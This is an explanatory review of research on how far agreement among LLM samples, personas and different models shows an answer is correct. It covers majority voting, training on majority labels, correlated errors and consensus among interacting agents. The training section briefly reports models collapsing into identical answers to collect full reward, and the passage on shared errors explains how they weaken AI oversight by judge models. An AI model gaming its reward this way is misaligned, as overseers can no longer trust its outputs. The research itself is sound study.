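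A thousand samples can distinguish a model that gives an answer 97% of the time from one that gives it 99.9% of the time, since about 30 samples would give a different answer in the first case and about one in the second. Ten samples would usually be unanimous in both cases. But the extra precision is useful as evidence only if answers with a 99.9% share are right more often than those with a 97% share, and the studies in the table took too few samples per question to measure that.

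Agreement can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples reach a consensus. It averaged about 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the vote was wrong just as often.

### Training on the majority's answers

Researchers also use agreement to train models on questions without an answer key. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a method in which the model answers each question 64 times and the most frequent answer serves as the label. The training program rewards responses that match the label and adjusts the model's weights to make such responses more likely. The model then answers again with the new weights.

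Training a model to agree with the majority can make it considerably more accurate. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on majority answers to mathematics problems. Its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 41.4%, close to the 43.9% it reached when trained on correct answers. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a small model debate each problem, then trained the model to prefer the majority's reasoning. On competition problems, the accuracy of a single answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 23% to 46%. The models also became more consistent.

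A model can improve without any outside information partly because a vote among its samples is often more accurate than a single sample, and training can transfer that advantage to the single sample. If the correct answer to a problem is the model's most common answer but has a probability of only 40%, rewarding it can raise that probability close to 100%.

The same process strengthens wrong answers when they are the most common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which a wrong answer wins the vote, so responses that give it receive the reward and correct responses receive none. The wrong answer then becomes more probable and wins the next vote by a larger margin. This loop is a bigger problem on harder benchmarks, where wrong majorities are more common. Wang and colleagues point out that taking more samples per question can't prevent it, and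 that without outside information there is generally no way to tell which majorities are wrong.

Training for too long can ruin the model. Ye and colleagues found that accuracy often rose at first and then dropped sharply, while the variety of answers shrank. Eventually the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems, which earns the full reward because the copies always agree. For methods that collapsed like this, the researchers reported results from the best point in training, which they found by testing the model on problems with known answers. The 41.4% therefore depended on having some correct answers.

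Agreement can rise faster than accuracy even without a collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares training Qwen2.5 7B on problems from a mathematics competition with majority labels and with correct ones. With majority labels, the share of samples that gave the most frequent answer rose much faster and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy stopped improving at about that point.

Training on majority answers rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct, so the copies will come to agree on questions they get wrong as well as on those they get right. Training on correct answers can also make copies agree more, but it rewards agreement only when the answer is correct.

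Suppose that, before such training, a model's modal answer is right on 70% of questions. Its copies are nearly unanimous on 60% of the questions where the modal answer is right and on 20% of those where it is wrong. Near-unanimity then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 3, which raises the probability from 70% to about 88%. Now suppose training makes the copies nearly unanimous on 99% of both kinds of question without changing any modal answer. Near-unanimity no longer changes the odds, so the probability stays at 70%, but an observer who relied on the old figures would still put it at about 88%.

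A single copy, however, has become more informative. Before training, it sometimes gave an answer other than the most common one, so a large vote could be more reliable than one sample even when the vote was not nearly unanimous. Now one copy is right about 70% of the time, as often as the vote, and the other 999 almost always give the same answer.

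## Can varied prompts or different models supply the missing independence?

Copies that answer the same prompt share the model's weights, the prompt's wording and any documents in the prompt. Someone who wants more independent votes can change any of these. It is easy to make the answers differ, but harder to make the votes less likely to be wrong together without making each one less accurate.

### More randomness

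Raising the temperature leaves the whole common cause in place. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models vote on yes-or-no tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. At temperature 0.7, each model answered every question three times. They measured dependence by latent correlation, the correlation between imagined continuous scores behind the votes. This is usually higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. For two samples of one model, the latent correlation had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples reduced their measure of costly mistakes by only 0.001 on average.

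A higher temperature would lower these correlations, but, as in the jury example, only by adding noise.

Varied answers can also hide shared errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna had thirty copies of a small model revise their answers to arithmetic problems without seeing one another's. The answers were about as varied as if the copies had chosen evenly among six options. But the effective number of voters, calculated from which copies were right, levelled off as the team grew. If the correct answer is 50, copies that say 41 and 57 disagree but are both wrong. When the wrong answers are spread out, the correct one can win a vote more easily, but no copy becomes more likely to find it.

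### Different wordings

Rewording the prompt for each copy removes the part of the shared error that comes from the wording, and that part can be large. For example, GPT-4.1's answers often changed when Ding shuffled the options. If each copy sees a different order, a preference for one position no longer pushes all the copies towards the same answer.

Varying the wording can make agreement more informative even if it doesn't make the vote more accurate. In the earlier example where near-unanimity multiplied the odds by 3, the copies were nearly unanimous on 60% of the questions where their most common answer was right and on 20% of the others. If varying the wording breaks up the agreement in half of the wrong cases but only a tenth of the right ones, those rates fall to 54% and 10%, and the factor rises to 5.4. These figures are invented. Errors that persist through every rewording still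 come from the weights, and more wordings can't reveal them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, varied the prompt's wording, the label order and the temperature for a panel of nine different models. The effective number of voters stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. But all nine received the same version each time, so the experiment shows only that their correlation didn't come from one particular prompt. It doesn't test what happens when copies of one model receive different prompts.

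### Personas

A persona is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) wrote 31 personas, including a feminist literary critic, a taxi driver and a pirate. Three models each judged which of two stories was more like a third, once with each persona. The table gives the accuracy on 200 such questions.

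| Model | Average persona | Vote of all personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 69.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| All three models together | 66.0% | 75.8% |

Within one model, the vote was three to five percentage points more accurate than the average persona. Some of this gain may not come from the personas, because a vote among 31 ordinary samples can also be more accurate than a single sample. Combining all three models was 1.3 points more accurate than the best single-model vote, a difference of fewer than three questions.

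The researchers also compared 18 practitioners, personas with a method or profession relevant to texts and analysis, with 13 everyday characters. The errors of two practitioners correlated at 0.39 on average, and those of two everyday characters at 0.46. By the formula for effective voters, even an unlimited number of practitioners would be worth at most 2.6 independent voters, and an unlimited number of everyday characters at most 2.2. The practitioners were slightly less accurate individually (71.0% against 71.7%) but slightly more accurate as a group (76.0% against 75.3%). These differences amount to one or two questions, so they are weak evidence that the lower correlation helped.

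Variety among the personas was a poor guide to the accuracy of their vote. On gpt-oss-20b, at least one persona was right on 99.8% of questions, the highest of any model, yet this model's vote was the least accurate. The questions had only two possible answers, so 31 random guesses would also almost always include the right one. Choosing the best personas didn't help. A group of eight scored 82% on the questions used to select it but only 70.5% on 400 new ones, compared with 70.25% for the vote of all the personas.

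Some personas change a model's judgment more than others. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert judged whether evidence supported a statement. The errors of the advocate and the expert correlated at 0.86, which makes the two worth about 1.08 independent voters. The sceptic's errors correlated with the advocate's at 0.52 overall and 0.29 on one of the datasets. Telling the model to doubt a claim seems to have changed what it looked for, while giving it a professional title changed little. The personas responded in turn, so some of the correlation may come from reading one another's responses. The system also took a majority vote before it considered the sceptic's veto, so the other two could decide the outcome even when the sceptic's judgment added useful information.

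A persona can also make each vote less accurate. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no difference, but that irrelevant details such as names or colours often lowered accuracy, even in the largest models. A panel of characters with random names and tastes could therefore have less correlated errors because each vote is noisier, as with copies sampled at a high temperature.

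### Different material

Giving copies different evidence should help more, because a copy may then know something that the others don't. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature zero to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings as officials or members of the public. They gave the model three kinds of examples:

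- five labelled clips from a fixed collection
- clips of the four people who first spoke closest in time to the speaker in the same meeting, with labels from the model's own previous round
- clips of the speakers just before and after, also with labels the model had produced

The three methods were correct for 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of 1,761 speakers. Each method shared 70% to 76% of its errors with at least one other method.

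Judging from the published figures, all three methods were wrong about the same roughly 120 speakers. If their errors had been independent and just as frequent, all three would have been wrong about the same five or so. The average correlation between two methods' errors works out to about 0.52, so the three methods were worth about 1.5 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. The vote's lead over the fixed collection was statistically significant, but its one-point lead over the best single method was not.

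The methods were not fully separate, since the third used labels that the second had produced. Still, using different material led each method to make some errors that the others did not, which changing the random seed at temperature zero could not do. About two thirds of the improvement over the fixed collection came from better material for a single method, and the rest came from voting.

### Different models make many of the same mistakes

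Changing the model replaces the weights. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing models let a team exceed the ceiling on its effective size. But models from different companies learn from overlapping data and often have similar designs, so replacing the weights removes only part of what the team's members have in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. For 349 models on a set where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after accounting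 for company and architecture.

The comparison with random choice probably overstates how much of the models' shared error comes from similar training. Some wrong options are so tempting that two people with no common background might both choose them. Where the answer key is wrong, two models can also appear to share a mistake when both are right. But a tempting option is still a common cause of errors, so anyone using agreement as evidence has to allow for it, even if similar training isn't what makes it tempting.

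Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because they are right. Their measure is

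similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they were independent. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them, nearly always on the right answer. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to each option instead of just its chosen answer.

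Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These models are now old and the trend may not continue, but a more recent test also found many shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

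Shared errors also limit how well a second model can check the first. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the answers of others. The marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli's study of a nine-judge panel shows how such correlations affect a majority vote. The judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each and counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. In a fourth test, RewardBench,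 the judges chose the better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of voters | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On the three main datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction for independent judges. Kohli made this prediction by simulating judges who had the same error rates but voted separately, allowing for some items being harder than others. Difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI. Much of the rest may come from items that are hard for language models but not for people.

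The panel did clearly worse than its best member on every dataset except MNLI, where its lead was within the noise. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, since finding the best judge requires an answer key. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time on MNLI, so polling all nine would have gained 4.5 points over picking one at random. If the judges can be tested first, using the best one alone may work better, because a majority vote gives weaker judges equal weight. Removing any one of six judges made the MNLI panel more accurate.

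Unanimity was still informative. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was right on 290 of them. The odds of being right were therefore 10 to 1 when the judges were unanimous, almost four times the odds of about 2.6 to 1 for the panel's majority on an average item. If the judges had been independent, far fewer than 29 of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

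Some of the errors on these datasets may reflect an interpretation the models share. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the models may draw the line between "contradicts" and "neither" differently from most annotators. But the effective number was only 2.7 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and it was 2.0 on RewardBench, which doesn't depend on these annotators.

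Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The correlation was about 0.39 between families, compared with 0.44 within a family, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy. Althoubi found that reasoning also made wrong answers from a single model coincide more often.

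### Separate authors can fail together

Shared errors don't even require shared training. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

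Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest, so the difficulty of the problem may itself have been a common cause. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the experiment as a test of one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Versions that sometimes fail together can still be worth having. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

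Climate scientists have a similar problem. Their models share code and simplifying assumptions, and estimates of the effective number of independent models are well below the number that research centres run.

### Rules that allow for dependence

If votes are correlated, an observer can at least interpret them correctly. Li and Hai begin with a model in which each voter has a score made up of a shared part and a private part:

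score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

W is the same for every voter, ε is separate for each, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The voter approves a proposal if the score falls below a cutoff, which depends on how often such voters approve good or bad proposals. The latent correlation is ρ. As voters are added, the private parts average out but W remains, so the probability of a wrong majority approaches

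Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each voter's accuracy and Φ⁻¹ reverses the normal curve function Φ. Pairs of open models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. If every voter is right 80% of the time, this gives a limit of 86% for the majority's accuracy. At 0.84, the mean for repeated samples of one model, the limit is 82%.

Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote when the models' votes are more correlated for bad proposals than for good ones. Suppose five models review a program. If it works, each approves it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Of the programs that don't work, 10% contain a bug that every model misses, and each model independently approves the rest with probability 0.2. All five models then approve 33% of working programs and 10% of broken ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. Exactly four approve 41% of working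 programs but only 0.6% of broken ones, a ratio of about 71. The one rejection strengthens the evidence that the program works because it rules out a bug that every model misses. An observer who knew that each model approves 80% of working programs and 28% of broken ones, but assumed the votes were independent, would calculate ratios of about 190 for five approvals and 19 for four.

Li and Hai used their measurements to decide how many approvals to require. The best threshold depends on how common bad proposals are and on how harmful it is to accept a bad one compared with rejecting a good one. They fitted a more detailed version of the model on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The chosen thresholds reduced expected losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. More than four fifths of that reduction came from accounting for how harmful each kind of error is, which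 someone who assumed independence could also have done. The rest came from modelling the dependence.

A rule can also depend on *which* voters agree. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges, so that two votes together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights. In one of its examples, the first and third judges usually agree, and the second usually differs from them. Suppose the first says no and the other two say yes. Someone who knew how each judge votes but assumed the judges were independent would put the probability of yes at 97%, when the true probability is 4%. This pattern of votes is rare whichever answer is correct, but it is about 25 times rarer when the correct answer is yes.

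The method estimates these terms from the votes, without an answer key. With ten judges, it was right 91% of the time on one task, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. On two other tasks, the figures were 79% compared with 69%, and 80% compared with 74%.

Kohli's results were much less encouraging. A standard method that infers each judge's error rates, and a vote weighted by measured accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that predicted for independent judges. Both methods ignore correlation between judges. A third method that uses it closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the panel's votes are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and that no weighting can raise that number to three.

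That conclusion seems too strong, because the effective number describes only how much the share of votes varies. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the pattern of votes can contain far more information. In their extreme case, each judge says yes half the time whatever the truth, but the judges tend to agree with one another only when the correct answer is yes. A single vote is therefore uninformative, but with enough judges the pattern identifies the correct answer almost perfectly. Real panels may have weaker patterns of this kind, and the two groups tested different tasks and rules. Balasubramanian and colleagues also compare mainly against voting, not against the best single judge.

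These methods have less information to use when the voters are copies of one model with the same prompt. The copies are interchangeable, so it makes no difference which of them agree, and a rule can only convert the vote count into odds.

### A second model or a second sample

The jury example can show how a second model compares with more samples of the first. Suppose models A and B both have the figures from that example, so each favours the right answer on 80% of questions. Suppose also that the correlation between A favouring the right answer and B favouring it is 0.4 across questions, close to what Kohli measured between different models. The two models then both favour the right answer on 70.4% of questions and both favour the wrong one on 10.4%. An observer who starts at even odds and hears only yeses should conclude the following.

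| Copies that say yes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| One of A | 2.85 | 74.0% |
| Two of A | 3.82 | 79.3% |
| 1,000 of A | 4.00 | 80.0% |
| One of A and one of B | 5.42 | 84.4% |
| 1,000 of A and one of B | 6.23 | 86.2% |
| 1,000 of A and 1,000 of B | 6.77 | 87.1% |

One answer each from A and B is stronger evidence than any number of answers from A alone. After the first answer from A, another 999 multiply the odds by 1.4, while a single answer from B multiplies them by 1.9. Further models would add less and less, because their errors are correlated too. If A's and B's errors were independent, a thousand copies of each would raise the probability to 94%.

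The second model is even more useful when it disagrees. If 1,000 copies of A answer yes and one copy of B answers no, the probability of yes falls from 80% to 62%. On questions where A favours the wrong answer, B favours the right one 48% of the time, while another copy of A with the same prompt never does.

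## How can a consensus that copies reached be told from one they began with?

Shared weights push copies of a model towards the same answers, whether or not the copies exchange messages. When they do exchange messages, one copy's answer can also cause another's. The final vote count doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the weights and how much from the messages.

### Following a leader

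Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied majority voting when the votes are not independent. In their best-known model, each voter adopts an opinion leader's view with probability π and otherwise relies on a private judgment. The leader's view and each private judgment have the same probability p > ½ of being right.

If the leader is right, following does no harm. If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by not following *and* judging correctly, which has probability (1 − π)p. A large majority then still gets the answer right if this probability exceeds ½. The accuracy of the crowd therefore approaches 100% only if

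π < 1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.7, the limit is about 0.29. If voters follow the leader 20% of the time, each is right 56% of the time when the leader is wrong, so a large crowd is almost always right. If they follow the leader 40% of the time, that figure drops to 42%. A large crowd is then almost always wrong when the leader is, and its accuracy is about 70%, the same as one voter's.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two votes in this model is π². The limit of 0.29 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08, so even weak influence can make a crowd's majority vote follow its leader's.

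The theorem also assumes that the private judgments are independent given the truth. Karge states this assumption explicitly, and copies of a model don't meet it. In the jury example, each copy has a 90% chance of giving the answer that its weights and prompt favour. Suppose the copies now also sometimes follow the first copy to post an answer. If they follow it less than 44% of the time, the majority still gives the favoured answer and is right on 80% of questions, as it would be without any contact. If they follow it more often, the majority always gives the first copy's answer, which is right on 74% of questions, so an observer who knows only which answer won learns no more from a thousand copies than from one.

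### Several routes to the same consensus

Suppose 24 copies discuss a claim and all end up giving it a probability of about 70%. They may all have given that estimate before the discussion. They may have started with different estimates and averaged them. A few copies may have happened to give 70% early on, and the rest may have followed. Or the messages may have moved all the estimates in one direction, as they would if the model tends to agree with whatever it reads.

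An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by assigning the copies' starting opinions, running the discussion many times, and comparing the results with what a copy says alone.

| Explanation | Result when the experimenter varies the starting opinions | What the consensus is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| The copies held the view already, or returned to it | Groups end in the same place, which matches a lone copy's answer | What the model is disposed to say |
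| The copies averaged their views | The end point moves with the starting average | Whatever the starting opinions were evidence for |
| An early lead spread | Different answers win in different runs, even from the same start | That the copies interacted; the choice of answer is largely chance |
| The messages pushed one way | Groups end in the same place, but a lone copy says something else | How the model responds to messages |

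None of these routes by itself makes the final count better evidence about the claim than the copies' initial opinions were. Discussion can improve the evidence if copies bring different documents or catch one another's mistakes, but showing that it did requires measuring whether the final answers are right more often than the first ones.

### Randomising the starting opinions

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, turns this idea into a measurement. Agents hold opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions, the model prior and its own starting opinion:

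new opinion = γ × neighbours' average + η × model prior + (1 − γ − η) × own starting opinion

The weight γ, the coupling gain, is how far an agent moves when its neighbours move by one point. The weight η is how strongly the model prior pulls the agent.

If all agents have equal influence overall, averaging this equation over the group replaces the neighbours' average with the group's own average. Write m₀ for that average at the start and m for its value once opinions have stopped changing. Then

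m = γm + η × model prior + (1 − γ − η)m₀

and solving for m gives

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κ × model prior, where κ = η / (1 − γ)

The experimenter runs many groups with different starting averages, plots each group's final average against its initial one, and fits a line, whose slope is 1 − κ. A slope near 1 means the group averaged its starting values, while a slope near 0 means it ended at the model prior regardless of where it started.

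The slope can be near 0 even when the copies listened to one another. When the pull towards the prior is weak, with η = 0.05, the prior accounts for about 6% of the final average if γ is 0.1, but half of it if γ is 0.9. With a high γ, copies give less weight to their starting opinions, and each passes the prior's influence on to the others.

The formula assumes that agents stay anchored to their starting opinions. In written discussions, Yang found that the models that moved most were anchored to their latest opinion instead. In that case, even a slight pull eventually brings the slope close to zero, because the slope after t rounds is (1 − η)^t. With η = 0.05, it is 0.60 after ten rounds and 0.08 after fifty. Yang's groups had only six to ten agents and ran for only a few rounds, so a slope near 1 in these experiments might not last through a longer discussion.

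### Averaging on some questions, the prior on others

Yang ran the test on six issues with four models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, all four models averaged the initial opinions. The slopes were close to 1, and the final average was within 1.5 points of the initial one.

The results were very different for plainly false claims. Groups discussing whether the Earth is flat started at an average of about 48. Groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 copies dropped by 46 points, while DeepSeek's dropped by 18 and Gemini's didn't move. On whether vaccines are harmful, Claude's and GPT-5.5's groups dropped by 27 or 28 points, DeepSeek's by 6.5 and Gemini's by less than one.

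These drops might instead be an artifact of the scale, because the model's prior for a flat Earth is close to 0, where the scale ends. Yang therefore repeated the test with numerical facts whose answers lie well inside the scale, starting some groups at 15 and others at 90. The table gives the slopes, each from three runs.

| Model | Share of Earth's surface covered by water (71%) | Share of the body that is water (60%) | Share of oxygen in air (21%) |
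|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen's groups moved to the correct figure from both above and below, which the ends of the scale can't explain. Gemini's groups mostly stayed near the average they started with.

Yang calls averaging genuine and convergence on the prior an artifact. That distinction is reasonable for studying social behaviour, but it doesn't show which consensus is more likely to be true. Gemini's groups averaged their starting opinions and so agreed that the Earth has roughly an even chance of being flat, while Claude's and GPT-5.5's groups overrode theirs and correctly concluded that it isn't flat.

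In ordinary use, nobody assigns the copies an opinion. They start from the model prior, so averaging their opinions returns that prior. A slope of 1 is a reason to trust a consensus only if the copies began with opinions worth averaging, such as conclusions from different documents.

### An earlier experiment, reread

Yang applies the test to a well-known result. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten copies of GPT-3.5 different personas and opinions, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reported its opinion. Groups tended to drift towards the truth. The average opinion ended at −1.33 for false claims and 0.52 for true ones.

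According to Yang, this result mixes up two mechanisms, averaging on debatable claims and the model's prior on settled facts. But all 15 of Chuang and colleagues' topics had a known answer, so none of the claims were debatable. They had also asked the agents for their opinions repeatedly without letting them interact, found a similar drift, and concluded that it came from a bias in the model. Yang's more useful addition is that the drift depends on the model, which Chuang and colleagues had raised only as a possibility.

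Their results also show how much a consensus can depend on the prompt. In one group, every agent began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, and the average fell from 2 to −1.3, so the group came to reject that claim. In another, every agent began by strongly rejecting the claim that warming is real, which is almost the same belief. That average rose only from −2 to −1.2, so the group still denied that the planet is warming.

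### Agreement is not automatic

Yang measured the coupling gain directly by changing one neighbour's stated opinion and recording how far the agent's own opinion moved. A change of ten points moved DeepSeek by 4.3 points and Claude by 1.5. A number that came from no one in particular had nearly the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, so the coupling gain seems to measure how a model responds to information in its prompt, whatever the source.

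A model's coupling gain was a poor predictor of whether its groups would agree. When six agents argued in writing, Claude's and GPT-5.5's groups ended within about five points of agreement, although these models had the lowest coupling gains. Groups of DeepSeek, which had the highest, stayed split, as did groups of Gemini and Qwen. A model's response to written arguments from a whole group was a better predictor. Across 16 models, its correlation with the final spread of opinions was −0.70.

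Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, also found large differences between models. They put 36 agents in a network and paid them only if all chose the same colour, with half earning more for red and half for blue. Six open models reached unanimity in 165 of 2,160 games, and ChatGPT 5.6-sol in 129 of 180. Since the agents' incentives were evenly split, unanimity is good evidence that they influenced one another, but not that red is better than blue.

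### Conventions with no right answer

Some researchers use tasks that have no correct answer. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. A program repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The copies could see their own last five games but were not told that they belonged to a larger group. In all four models they tested, the whole population came to use one letter.

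Ashery and colleagues also recorded which letters agents chose in their first game, before they had any history. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A in that game, and populations always settled on A, so the consensus was there from the start. When the choice was among ten letters that didn't include A, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference in their first game, so the agreement that followed must have come from playing.

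Some letters still became the consensus more often than others, even in models with no initial preference. Ashery and colleagues traced the reason in Llama 3.1 70B, using only two letters, Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in the first game and 56.3% by the third, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45% of the time. Later games amplified the difference.

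A model can therefore have a bias that doesn't show when a copy answers alone. Balanced first answers show that the consensus wasn't there at the start, but the weights may still have influenced which one emerged. An experimenter can test for this by running several separate populations. If ten populations each choose from ten letters and all settle on the same one, chance is a very poor explanation, since it would produce that result about once in a billion tries.

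*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Its agents chose among three meaningless strings, such as "fmhja", and remembered the last 20 they had heard. When every agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, each string became the consensus in some runs, although the runs differed only in their random draws. A population's agreement on a string is therefore evidence that its members talked, and of almost nothing else.

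### Are the copies recalling the experiment?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that such conventions may not be spontaneous. The models' training data probably includes the large scientific literature on naming games, so the agents may be reproducing published results. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy, and many also predicted that play would settle on one option. A second objection is that the simulation made agents favour the last word that had matched, which would make some convergence trivial.

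In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the models took the game to have two players. If every pair stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would stick to different letters and the population would never agree. Recall also does not easily explain why a settled convention would collapse. Yet small groups of agents that always played another letter could overturn one, in one case with 2% of the population. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a convention even without such a group.

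The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since the agents could not have learned to prefer M to Q from any published result, but it is less convincing about why they converge at all. In the two-letter game, agents repeated a letter after a first success 99% of the time and switched after a first failure 97% of the time. A model could easily have learned that rule from its training data, and the rule is enough to make a population converge. Barrie and Törnberg note that people have the same problem, as economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

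Later work suggests that many models share a rule of this kind. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran naming games with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without a history, the copies chose almost evenly among ten letters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then gave two models from other companies 240 histories from early in the games, when there was still little consensus. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%, where chance would give 10%. In general, the agents chose whatever their partners had recently been choosing.

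When weighing a consensus, it matters little whether the copies worked out this rule or remembered it, because either way the rule comes from the weights and the letter comes from the history of play. The 95% figure also means that a second company's model adds little evidence if it joins a conversation already under way. It will probably pick the same letter, but only because it has read the same history.

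### Talking a group into a falsehood

Agreeing on a convention is harmless because any letter will do. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, instead studied groups discussing factual claims, including popular myths such as the three-second memory of goldfish. Dhayalkar measured how confident each of eight small open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) was in a claim after hearing a peer's opinion, for 49 combinations of its own earlier confidence and the peer's. These measurements gave a rule for how each model's confidence changes, which Dhayalkar used to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds.

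For four of the eight models, the simulated populations ended up believing false claims. The shape of the network made almost no difference. Keeping 10% of the agents 95% confident of the claim whatever they heard had little effect. It moved the population's average confidence by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

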